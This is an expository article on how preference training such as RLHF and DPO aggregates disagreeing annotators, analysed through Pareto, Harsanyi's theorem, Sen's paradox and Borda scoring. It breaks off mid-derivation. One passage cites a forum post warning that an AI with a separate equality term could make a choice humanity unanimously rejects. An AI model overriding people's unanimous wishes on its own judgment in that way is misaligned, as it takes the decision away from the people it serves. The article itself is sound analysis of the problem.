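# Distributive constraints in AI systems trained on stated human preferences

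## How preference training works, and the question of who gains from it

Preference training uses people's judgements of an AI model's outputs to shape its behaviour. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows people several responses to the same prompt, asks which they prefer, and adjusts the model until it tends to produce the kind they pick. Developers use the method to turn large language models, which at first can only continue a text, into assistants that answer questions and follow instructions.

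When people disagree about which responses are better, a single model cannot suit them all equally well. The training procedure then determines whose preferences the model meets, usually without anyone having chosen that outcome. A distributive constraint is a requirement on how the resulting gains and losses are spread across people. It might require that no group fall below a certain level of benefit, or that the worst-off group do as well as possible. A developer can build this requirement into the quantity that training maximises or impose it as a separate limit. Economists study how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, a problem they call social choice. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that training an AI system to respect human preferences becomes a social choice problem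 as soon as the system's decisions affect more than one person, and that standard RLHF largely sidesteps this problem.

### From comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, is an early and well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three training steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The developers split each ranking into pairs (a ranking of nine gives 36) and used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each response a score meant to predict human preference. Third, the developers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that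 its responses scored well. A person whose comparisons serve as training data is called an annotator, and the resulting behaviour is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

The step from comparisons to scores rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

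$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

When two responses to a prompt have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so the zero point is a convention. The InstructGPT team set it at the average score of the answers its contractors wrote.

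To find the scores, the developer minimises the logistic loss over all pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the reward model already scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, the pair adds only 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the preferred response two points lower, the pair adds 2.13, and training pushes the scores toward reversing that order.

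The language model then has to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes the new policy for drifting from the old one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model producing the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results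 so that they sum to one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges this solution to express a response's score as $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when two responses are compared. Putting the expression for the score into the logistic loss lets a developer train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

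### What a single score does with disagreement

If 70 of 100 annotators prefer the first of two responses, a reward model that is free to fit this pair will score the first response higher by $\ln(70/30)$, about 0.85 points, because that gap reproduces the 70% share.

Two quite different populations can produce a 70% preference for one response over another. In one, everybody finds the first response slightly better, but each person picks the second 30% of the time through haste or a passing mood. In the other, 70 people out of 100 firmly want the first response and 30 firmly want the second. Favouring the first response is good for everyone in the first population but disadvantages 30 people in the second. The pooled answers can't distinguish the two cases, though asking the same people again would. To save money, most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were labelled by a single contractor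 each, so even two people's answers could rarely be compared.

The distinction matters more when the penalty, set by $\beta$, is weak. If the starting model gives the two responses equal probability, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy produces them in the ratio 70 to 30. With $\beta = 0.5$ the favoured response comes up about 84% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are roughly 4,800 to 1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the penalty is weak, policy optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that looked minor in the reward model. This sharpening is welcome if the 30 dissenting answers were mistakes, but if they came from people who preferred the other response, a weak penalty means those people almost never get the response they wanted.

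Standard practice treats disagreements between annotators as errors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states the assumption that each item has a latent strength and that people's reported preferences are a noisy reflection of it. On this view, annotators are interchangeable, as Halpern and colleagues put it, and their conflicting answers are imperfect measurements of one common truth. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists this as one of three assumptions built into the pipeline. The other two are that people have a preference about each response and that the labelling task captures it.

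The assumption is reasonable for some tasks. An annotator who prefers a response with an arithmetic mistake has probably missed the mistake. The InstructGPT data also offer the assumption some support. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, but their disagreements did not closely match the divisions between groups of contractors. When the developers split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, the models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But the contractors were very similar to one another. They were hired through two platforms, were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and had been screened partly for agreement with the researchers. A small gap within such a pool is weak evidence about people outside it.

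Evidence from wider pools suggests otherwise. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, whose preferences about AI responses were subjective and depended on context. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites findings that models mispredict the preferences of minority annotators even where they predict the majority's well. Carelessness alone would not produce that pattern, because careless answers do not cluster by group.

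Disagreements in preference data reflect both error and real conflict between people's preferences, in proportions that vary with the task. Where the conflict is real, fitting a single score amounts to choosing a rule for combining preferences, one close to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a policy built on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

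### Stated and revealed preferences

An annotator's comparison is a stated preference, meaning a choice, ranking or rating that a person gives when asked. Economists have traditionally relied on revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do in ordinary life. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine learning uses both. Recommender systems, for example, often use revealed preferences, on the assumption that people engage with the items they find most rewarding.

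People's behaviour can be a misleading guide to their preferences. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes a smart pantry that records a person eating Doritos whenever they are on offer. The system infers that the person prefers Doritos, but the person may prefer healthier food and give in to habit. Asking people what they prefer avoids this error, though stated preferences have other flaws.

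Stated and revealed preferences also differ in who bears the result. Someone who chooses crisps eats them, whereas an annotator is paid to judge an answer that is usually meant for someone else. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, had to guess what the author of each prompt had wanted. The usual model of noisy choice does not represent this difference. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility (a number for how well the option satisfies the person), whether the choice is a click or a survey answer. Bradley–Terry is the version of this model for two options.

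### Who can gain or lose

Annotators are the only people whose preferences enter the training data directly, and they may never use the finished product. Users who were not asked for their preferences far outnumber the annotators, and they benefit to the extent that they happen to share the annotators' tastes. Third parties neither label data nor use the system, but its decisions affect them.

Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as fitted to the preferences of their contractors and to their own, since the researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The team thought it was impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences at once. As a distributive remedy, they suggested that developers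 might give more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

Kidney exchange shows how preference training can affect third parties. A patient with a willing but incompatible donor can swap donors with other patients in the same position, and an algorithm works out the swaps. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, paid 289 online workers a dollar each to choose between fictional patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. Each worker judged all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 answers, which gave a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank a score of 1 and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission a score of 0.003.

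The algorithm used these scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that gave the same number of transplants. In simulations covering five years, it matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores. Patients of every profile fared about equally without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, patients with the top profile were matched nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the effect fell on patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donors' blood types. The scores thus shifted transplants from some patients to others without adding any, based on the judgments of people who had no personal stake in the outcome. The researchers called the work a proof of concept and said that a real exchange would have to involve patients, donors and doctors in setting the weights.

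*Aggregation* calls preferences about what other people receive "nosy", as opposed to "private". When preferences are nosy, there are two distributions to consider, one of satisfaction among the people who state preferences and one of goods among the people who receive them. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure the first. For each respondent, they compute how much better the system's choices are than a coin flip, judged by that person's own preferences, and they apply the measure to kidney allocation among other cases. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, likewise sought to serve respondents whose views on priority vary widely. But if every respondent favours young patients, a system that follows their preferences satisfies them all equally and still leaves older patients at a disadvantage.

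Language models can side with the majority more often than people do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) put 14 choices between two patients to eight models, 60 times each. Human respondents had picked the patient the majority passed over in 17% of their answers. The models did so in between 0.2% and 6% of theirs, so such a patient would have had almost no chance with most of them. Newer models have since replaced these, and the experiment cannot show that preference training caused the difference.

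### Other things that go by the name of fairness

"Fairness" has many technical meanings. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Reuel and Ma (2024) catalogue definitions that range from how bandwidth is divided in a computer network to how close a robot comes to different groups of people, and they list fairness in RLHF as a research gap. Of the definitions they catalogue, the closest to distributive constraints are the welfare-based ones, which rank outcomes by a function of everyone's utilities.

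In discussions of language models, the word usually refers to social bias, meaning stereotyped or demeaning treatment of groups in a model's text. Researchers test for it with benchmarks such as CrowS-Pairs, on which InstructGPT did not significantly improve over GPT-3. These benchmarks measure how a model writes about people, whereas a distributive constraint concerns what people get from it. An assistant could write about the elderly without stereotypes and still give answers that most elderly users find useless.

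A more technical usage concerns the rewards themselves. In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025; a different Ouyang from InstructGPT's) note that a reward model can order every pair correctly and yet score a bad answer to one kind of prompt above a good answer to another kind. Training on such scores tilts the policy towards the first kind. They add a term to the loss that rewards an even spread of scores across training samples, and they distinguish this from social bias. Their scheme distributes reward among items of data, such as long and short responses, so a reward model could treat all of those evenly and still rank responses against the preferences of the same 30 annotators on every prompt.

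### A running example

Suppose an assistant has 100 users, 70 in group M and 30 in group N, and members of the same group want the same things. The developer can train any one of four policies, and the table gives the utility of each policy to each member of M and N. Assume the numbers are comparable between people, so a 5 for someone in M is worth as much as a 5 for someone in N, and 0 means the assistant is no use to the person.

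| Policy | Utility of each member of M (70 people) | Utility of each member of N (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 5 |
| C | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

If the developer asked everyone to compare the policies, all the people in M would rank A first and all the people in N would rank it last. Which policy should the developer train?

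## What the Pareto criterion settles and what it leaves open

The developer can reject policy D without weighing one group against the other. Policy B gives each member of M a 7 instead of a 4 and each member of N a 5 instead of a 4, so all 100 users would vote to replace D with B. They would also vote to replace D with C. Economists attribute this way of ranking options to Vilfredo Pareto and use three versions of it. In the definitions, $u_i(x)$ is person $i$'s utility under policy $x$.

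- Weak Pareto: if $u_i(x) > u_i(y)$ for every person, then $x$ is better than $y$.
- Strong Pareto: if $u_i(x) \ge u_i(y)$ for every person and $u_i(x) > u_i(y)$ for at least one, then $x$ is better than $y$.
- Pareto indifference: if $u_i(x) = u_i(y)$ for every person, then $x$ and $y$ are equally good.

Weak Pareto is enough to reject D. The strong version matters when some people are indifferent between two policies. If a fifth policy gave M a 7 and N a 4, members of M would be indifferent between it and B, and weak Pareto would not rank the two. Under strong Pareto, B is better because N gains and M loses nothing. Under Pareto indifference, two policies that phrase their answers differently but give every user the same utility are equally good, however the developer arrived at them.

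A policy is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. A, B and C are all Pareto-efficient, because A gives M the most, C gives N the most, and switching from B to either of them makes one group worse off. The criterion ranks only two of the six pairs among the four policies, B over D and C over D.

The Pareto criterion does not rank every pair, and A and D are one such pair. Moving from D to A would raise each member of M by 6 points and lower each member of N by 3, so N would vote against it. A is efficient and D is not, but the Pareto criterion does not rank A above D, and D is more equal. D is inefficient only because B and C are available. If the developer could train only A or D, both would be efficient.

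In their work on alignment, Wojtowicz and colleagues use an even weaker requirement. They call a method unanimous if it picks the best option whenever all participants have identical preferences. M and N disagree, so a method that trained D for them could still be unanimous. Standard reward models can go against a preference that everyone shares, so even the modest Pareto check is worth making.

### Pareto as a minimum and as a stopping point

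The usual argument for treating the Pareto criterion as a minimum requirement is that nobody could complain about a change everyone prefers. This argument holds only if everyone affected has a say, and the patients in the kidney exchange study had no say.

It also matters why people agree. Suppose the developer proposes a training run that will produce either A or A′, which gives M a 1 and N a 10. Members of M are 90% sure that the result will be A, and members of N are 90% sure that it will be A′. Each group expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 from the run, so everyone prefers it to B. But the groups cannot both be right about the odds, and one of them will end up with a 1 whatever happens. No shared estimate would make both groups prefer the run to B, since M would prefer it only if the chance of A were above 2/3, and N only if that chance were below 5/9.

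The economist John Harsanyi suggested in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that readers with doubts about people's actual preferences substitute the preferences people would have with perfect information, logic and care. That would remove the false agreement about the training run, but it would also leave the developer relying on preferences far removed from any that annotators state.

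A member of N might also object that B gives M more. If the gap bothers the members of N, their utility of 5 should already reflect that. If it doesn't, keeping D for the sake of equality means asking everyone to give something up for no one's benefit, which philosophers call levelling down.

Economists have also had a reason to stop at the Pareto criterion, since it doesn't require them to compare one person's utility with another's. According to Econlib, Pareto offered it as a way around the alleged impossibility of such comparisons. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, agrees that economists can analyse Pareto efficiency without these comparisons but need them for questions of equality and distribution, though he thinks the comparisons are defensible.

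The Pareto criterion avoids comparing one person's utility with another's. If every number in N's column were multiplied by 100, the Pareto results would stay the same, whereas a rule that adds up all 100 users' utilities would switch from A to C. But the developer still has to train one of the options, and choosing A over B means accepting N's loss for the sake of M's gain, even if no one adds up the utilities.

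The developer might try to avoid this problem by starting from the current policy and making only changes that harm nobody. The result then depends entirely on the starting point. A developer starting from D could move to B or C, but one starting from A has to keep it, because every alternative would make M worse off. Whichever group happens to be doing well at the start can therefore block any change that would harm it.

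### Harsanyi's theorem

By the 1950s, Pareto's followers had largely discredited the idea of social welfare as a sum of utilities. The economist Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's situation into a single number. Each person could choose the function's form according to their own values. Economists generally agreed that the number should rise when someone gained and no one lost, and they imposed no other restriction. Harsanyi showed that far fewer forms remain once the options include gambles.

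His theorem has three premises. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. Whoever chooses on society's behalf, here the developer, also ranks gambles by the expected value of some number, $S$. The developer obeys Pareto indifference, meaning that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the developer is too.

Harsanyi relied on axioms from the economist Jacob Marschak for the first two premises. A person's preferences must rank every pair of prospects consistently and have no sudden jumps, and there must be at least four prospects that the person does not regard as equally good. The axiom Harsanyi considered decisive is substitution, which requires that swapping one prospect for an equally good one inside a larger gamble does not change how good the person considers the gamble.

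It follows that $S$ is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an intuitive proof with two people and some fruit, and the same steps work for M and N. Set $S$ to zero for a policy that is useless to everyone, and compare two coin flips:

- Heads gives policy B (7 for M, 5 for N), and tails gives the useless policy (0 for both).
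- Heads gives M a 7 and N a 0, and tails gives M a 0 and N a 5.

Members of M face an even chance of 7 or 0 in both cases, and members of N face an even chance of 5 or 0. Everyone is indifferent, so by Pareto indifference the developer is as well. Since the developer ranks gambles by the expected value of $S$,

$$\tfrac12 S(7,5) + \tfrac12 S(0,0) = \tfrac12 S(7,0) + \tfrac12 S(0,5), \qquad\text{so}\qquad S(7,5) = S(7,0) + S(0,5).$$

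The value of B therefore splits into a part for M and a part for N. To find M's part, note that M is indifferent between a certain 7 and a 70% chance of 10 with a 30% chance of 0. N gets 0 either way. Pareto indifference then gives $S(7,0) = 0.7\,S(10,0)$, which means that M's part grows in direct proportion to M's utility. The same argument applies to N, and the result is

$$S = w\,u_M + (1-w)\,u_N,$$

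after rescaling so that the weights sum to one.

The proof uses imaginary policies, such as one that gives M a 7 and N nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this freedom to recombine outcomes but didn't state it until 1992. Mathematicians have proved the theorem without it, though the algebra is less intuitive and the weights may no longer be unique. Pareto indifference also allows negative weights, so a developer who wanted to harm N would satisfy the premises. Harsanyi pointed out that ruling out negative weights takes a further postulate, and strong Pareto is enough.

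Nothing in the premises fixes $w$, and in the example the choice depends on it.

| Policy | Score with weight $w$ on M | $w = 0.7$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 + 9w$ | 7.3 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| B | $5 + 2w$ | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| D | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

A wins when $w$ is above 4/7, B wins between 1/4 and 4/7, and C wins below 1/4. Weighting the groups by population ($w = 0.7$) therefore selects A, while weighting them equally ($w = 0.5$) selects B.

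The thresholds are easier to judge per person. Moving from A to B takes 3 points from each of 70 people (210 in total) and gives 4 points to each of 30 people (120 in total). B is therefore better than A only if a point for someone in N counts more than 1.75 times as much as a point for someone in M. C is better than B only if a point for someone in N counts more than seven times as much. Weighting the two groups equally makes it count 2⅓ times as much.

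Harsanyi thought there were rational grounds for equal weights. He asked his readers to imagine choosing for a society with an equal chance of ending up in the place of any member, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Someone choosing this way would have a 70% chance of belonging to M and would choose A, for an expected utility of 7.3. The forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that he believed this gave him the average of everyone's utilities without any further ethical postulate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk instead reach equal weights through a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

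Counting each person equally settles the weights. If the table's numbers are comparable between people, a developer who counts people equally and accepts Harsanyi's premises has to train A. Someone who prefers B needs a reason to count groups instead of individuals, or must reject one of the premises. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite the theorem to justify using weighted sums in alignment and leave the designer to set the weights.

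The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether Harsanyi's utilities measure well-being, since they come from people's choices between gambles and need not be proportional to how well off people are. Suppose the table records well-being, and utility is its square root because people dislike risking what they have. With population weights, A then scores 2.514 and B scores 2.523, so B narrowly wins. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point, but argue that the theorem still implies that if extra well-being counts for less when one person gambles with it, it should also count for less when it goes to people who are already well off.

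A weighted sum can also fail to select some efficient policies. If B gave M a 6 and N a 4.5, it would still be efficient among the four, but no value of $w$ would select it, because a gamble with a one-in-six chance of A and otherwise C would be better for both groups, giving M an expected 6.25 and N an expected 4.75. The actual B can be selected because no gamble between A and C matches it for both groups.

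### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Suppose the two groups have equal weight and the developer can train A, its mirror image A′, or C, or flip a coin to choose between A and A′.

| Choice | If heads (M, N) | If tails (M, N) | Expected utility (M, N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 10, 1 | 10, 1 | 10, 1 |
| Coin flip between A and A′ | 10, 1 | 1, 10 | 5.5, 5.5 |
| C for certain | 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5, 5.5 |

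All three score 5.5 on Harsanyi's weighted sum, so by his theorem they are equally good. Many people would disagree, and could do so in two ways.

The coin flip might seem better than A because it gives N a chance. Diamond (1967) made this objection with a similar example in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's article. He accepted that an individual should follow the substitution axiom but denied that society should. Under that axiom, because A and A′ are equally good overall, the developer can replace A′ with A inside the coin flip without making it worse overall, but N then loses its chance. The objection appeals to fairness in expectation, the idea that prospects should be spread evenly across people before anyone knows how the coin will land. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (1994) traces a line of criticism to Diamond's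 comment, including a fuller discussion by Sen in 1970.

C might also seem better than the coin flip because the flip always leaves one group with a utility of 1. This is a concern for fairness in outcomes, or how utility is spread once the coin has landed. A developer who holds this view can keep the substitution axiom but has to give up Pareto indifference for gambles, since each group expects 5.5 in both cases and is therefore indifferent. The same objection applies to the first step of Harsanyi's proof, which treats a coin flip where both groups benefit or neither does as exactly as good as one where only one group benefits.

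Harsanyi maintained his position in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), where he defended the sure-thing principle, under which a comparison of two gambles should ignore any event in which they give the same result. If the coin lands heads, flipping it and choosing A outright both lead to A, so only tails matters. If it lands tails, the choice is between A and A′, which are equally good. Harsanyi called the principle an absolutely compelling requirement of rationality for serious policy decisions. He also thought that people who want a more egalitarian rule should give up the Pareto premise rather than the sure-thing principle, and admit that they are sometimes putting equality ahead of human welfare.

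The case for his side is clearest after the flip. Suppose the coin lands heads and the developer is about to train A. If flipping a coin was better than training A before, it seems it should still be better now, so the developer should flip again, and keep flipping without ever training anything. Diamond's defenders can answer that N has already had its chance, and that a fair draw in the past makes this situation different from simply choosing A. The answer is coherent, but it makes the value of a policy depend on how the developer chose it as well as on what it gives people.

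Fairness in outcomes has a different drawback. If the winning group's utility in the coin flip rises from 10 to 10.2, each group expects 5.6, and everyone now prefers the flip to C. A developer who still chooses C for the sake of equality overrules all 100 users. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what a powerful AI should aim at, warns that an AI with a separate term for equality in its objective could likewise make a choice that humanity unanimously rejects.

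That warning is less decisive than it sounds, because the users are unanimous only while they do not know how the coin will land. Once it lands, one group regrets not having C. A developer who judged C to be fairer than either A or A′ would have chosen C even knowing the result in advance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several philosophers and economists who accept the Pareto principle for settled outcomes and reject it for uncertain prospects.

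For an AI model, the difference between a fair chance and a fair result depends on how often the coin is flipped. If the developer flips it once before training, one group gets a utility of 1 for as long as the model is in use. If the model randomises separately on each prompt, a frequent user gets both kinds of answer many times and ends up near the average, provided that utility adds up across prompts. A fair chance then gives a nearly fair result. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider only averages, so they treat picking one participant at random and following that person's preferences as equivalent to any single model with the same expected effects. For a one-off decision such as who gets a kidney, the average doesn't show whether the result is fair or only the chance was.

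### Rules that use more than utilities

A developer might care about things other than how satisfied people are, such as whether annotators consented to the use of their data. Economists call a rule welfarist if it ranks options only by people's utilities. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, proved that, under a mild continuity assumption, every non-welfarist rule will sometimes go against a unanimous preference.

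Suppose policy B has a twin that also gives M a 7 and N a 5. The developer trained B on data from people who consented and the twin on data from people who did not, but users don't care about this difference. The developer treats consent as worth 0.3 points of average utility. With population weights, B scores 6.4 + 0.3 = 6.7, and the twin scores 6.4. If the developer then makes the twin slightly faster, raising each user's utility by 0.1, every user prefers the twin, but its score of 6.5 is still lower than B's.

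The general proof works the same way. If a rule uses anything besides utilities, there must be two options that give each person the same utility but receive different scores. Suppose the lower-scoring option is changed to give everyone a little more of some good that they all want. If the score changes continuously with the amount of that good, a small enough addition cannot reverse the order. Everyone is then better off under the option that the rule ranks lower.

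The continuity assumption excludes rules in which other considerations only break ties. For example, a developer could rank policies by average utility and look at consent only when two averages were exactly equal. Such a rule would respect every unanimous preference, but consent would almost never affect the ranking.

Kaplow and Shavell see the result as a reason to give up many popular principles, including the ideas that rewards should follow merit and that a punishment should fit the crime. Someone who holds such a principle can draw the opposite conclusion. Caring about consent for its own sake means being willing to give up something for it, and in this case the developer would give up at most 0.3 points on average. The example also counts only the users' utilities. If the annotators mind how the developer uses their data, counting their utilities too would probably end the unanimity.

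Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) published a comment under the same title, disputing how far the result reaches. They accepted the proof for a single society with fixed preferences. But social choice theorists usually take welfarism to mean that the same function of utilities should apply to every society, whatever its members' preferences. Extending the result that far requires additional assumptions, such as transitivity and independence, that Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang regarded as strong. In a reply, again under that title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but called the point irrelevant to their purpose. The principles they were attacking use information other than utilities within a single society, so the original proof already covers those principles. They added that they found the extra assumptions compelling.

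This disagreement matters a good deal for distributive constraints, though. Suppose a developer gives N extra weight because earlier products neglected its members, and would use different weights for a population with a different history. The reason for the weights is unrelated to anyone's utility. But with the weights fixed, the developer ranks policies for this population by utilities alone, and as long as every weight is positive, a policy that everyone prefers to another will rank above it. Kaplow and Shavell's proof therefore does not count against choosing weights on grounds of fairness.

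The Pareto criterion does count against equalising what people receive without regard to what they want. The Pigou-Dalton principle, a familiar egalitarian principle, favours small transfers from people who have more to people who have less. Fleurbaey and Trannoy extended it to several goods at once and found that it works well if everyone has the same preferences but conflicts severely with Pareto if they do not. In a two-user example of this conflict, Ann's utility is three times the detail of her answers plus their speed, and Bob's is the detail plus three times the speed.

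| Stage | Ann's detail and speed | Bob's detail and speed | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 19 | 4, 12 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 6, 18 | 5, 13 | 36 | 44 |
| 3 | 11, 3 | 20, 8 | 36 | 44 |
| 4 | 12, 4 | 19, 7 | 40 | 40 |

At stage 1 Ann has more of both goods, so transferring one unit of each to Bob makes stage 2 better. Stage 3 gives both users the same utilities as stage 2, so by Pareto indifference it is equally good. At stage 3 Bob has more of both goods, so transferring one unit of each to Ann makes stage 4 better still. Stage 4 should therefore be better than stage 1. But Ann and Bob each have a utility of 40 at both stages, so by Pareto indifference the two stages are equally good. A developer who wants to equalise has to decide whether to equalise people's utilities or the features of the service they get.

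### Sen's liberal paradox

Pareto can also conflict with people's freedom to make their own choices. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from a common complaint about majority rule, which is that it allows people to interfere in matters that are none of their business. If you prefer pink walls to white ones, you should be able to have them even if most of the community would like yours to be white. Sen asked whether a social ranking could respect even a very small amount of this kind of freedom, and imposed three conditions:

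- The method has to work whatever preferences people have.
- It has to satisfy weak Pareto.
- At least two people must each have one pair of options over which their own preference decides society's ranking.

He proved that no method satisfies all three.

Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sexual content. One of two people, Prude or Lewd, could read it, or it could go unread. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread.

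Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's own business, and he prefers "nobody", so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's own business, and he prefers "Lewd", so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Respecting both choices therefore puts "Lewd" above "Prude". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so weak Pareto requires the opposite order. The result is a cycle in which every option is worse than some other.

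The paradox arises only if people have nosy preferences about what others get. One way out is to disregard such preferences, so that the method no longer has to work for every set of preferences people might have. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* extends the paradox to the republican idea of freedom developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit, and argues that restricting people's preferences is not such an easy way out in that case. Another way out is to let people trade their rights. Prude could agree to read the book on condition that Lewd does not, and both would prefer that to Lewd reading it. Many critics have similarly argued that Sen's third condition misdescribes rights because it doesn't let people waive them voluntarily. Sen himself was willing to limit the Pareto principle, since he thought it could have deeply illiberal consequences when people care about each other's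 private choices.

An assistant that adapts to each user could face Sen's problem. One adult user might want it to write explicit fiction, while another wants above all that it write none for anyone. If the developer asks people to compare policies for the whole user base, their answers will combine what they want for themselves with what they want for others. A unanimous preference could then override choices that each user would expect to make alone. Applying the Pareto criterion only to people's preferences about the responses they receive themselves avoids this, but the developer cannot isolate those preferences from comparisons of whole policies.

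## Who gains under standard preference training

In the running example, standard preference training would choose policy A, which gives each member of M a 10 and each member of N a 1. We can see why by treating the four policies as four responses to a single prompt and assuming that people always pick the response that gives them more utility. The table shows the share of the 100 users who prefer each row's response to each column's.

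| Response | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | – | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.10 |

The last column shows each response's Borda score, the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. A Bradley–Terry reward model that can give each response any score will rank the responses in order of their Borda scores.

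### Why the reward follows the Borda score

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. It assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons and draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution. Write $q(z)$ for the chance of drawing response $z$, and $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, counting a response paired with itself as a tie. The logistic loss is then

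$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,z} q(y)\,q(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

Raising the score of one response $y$ changes the loss at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = q(y)\sum_{z} q(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big].$$

At the minimum this rate is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_{z} q(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_{z} q(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

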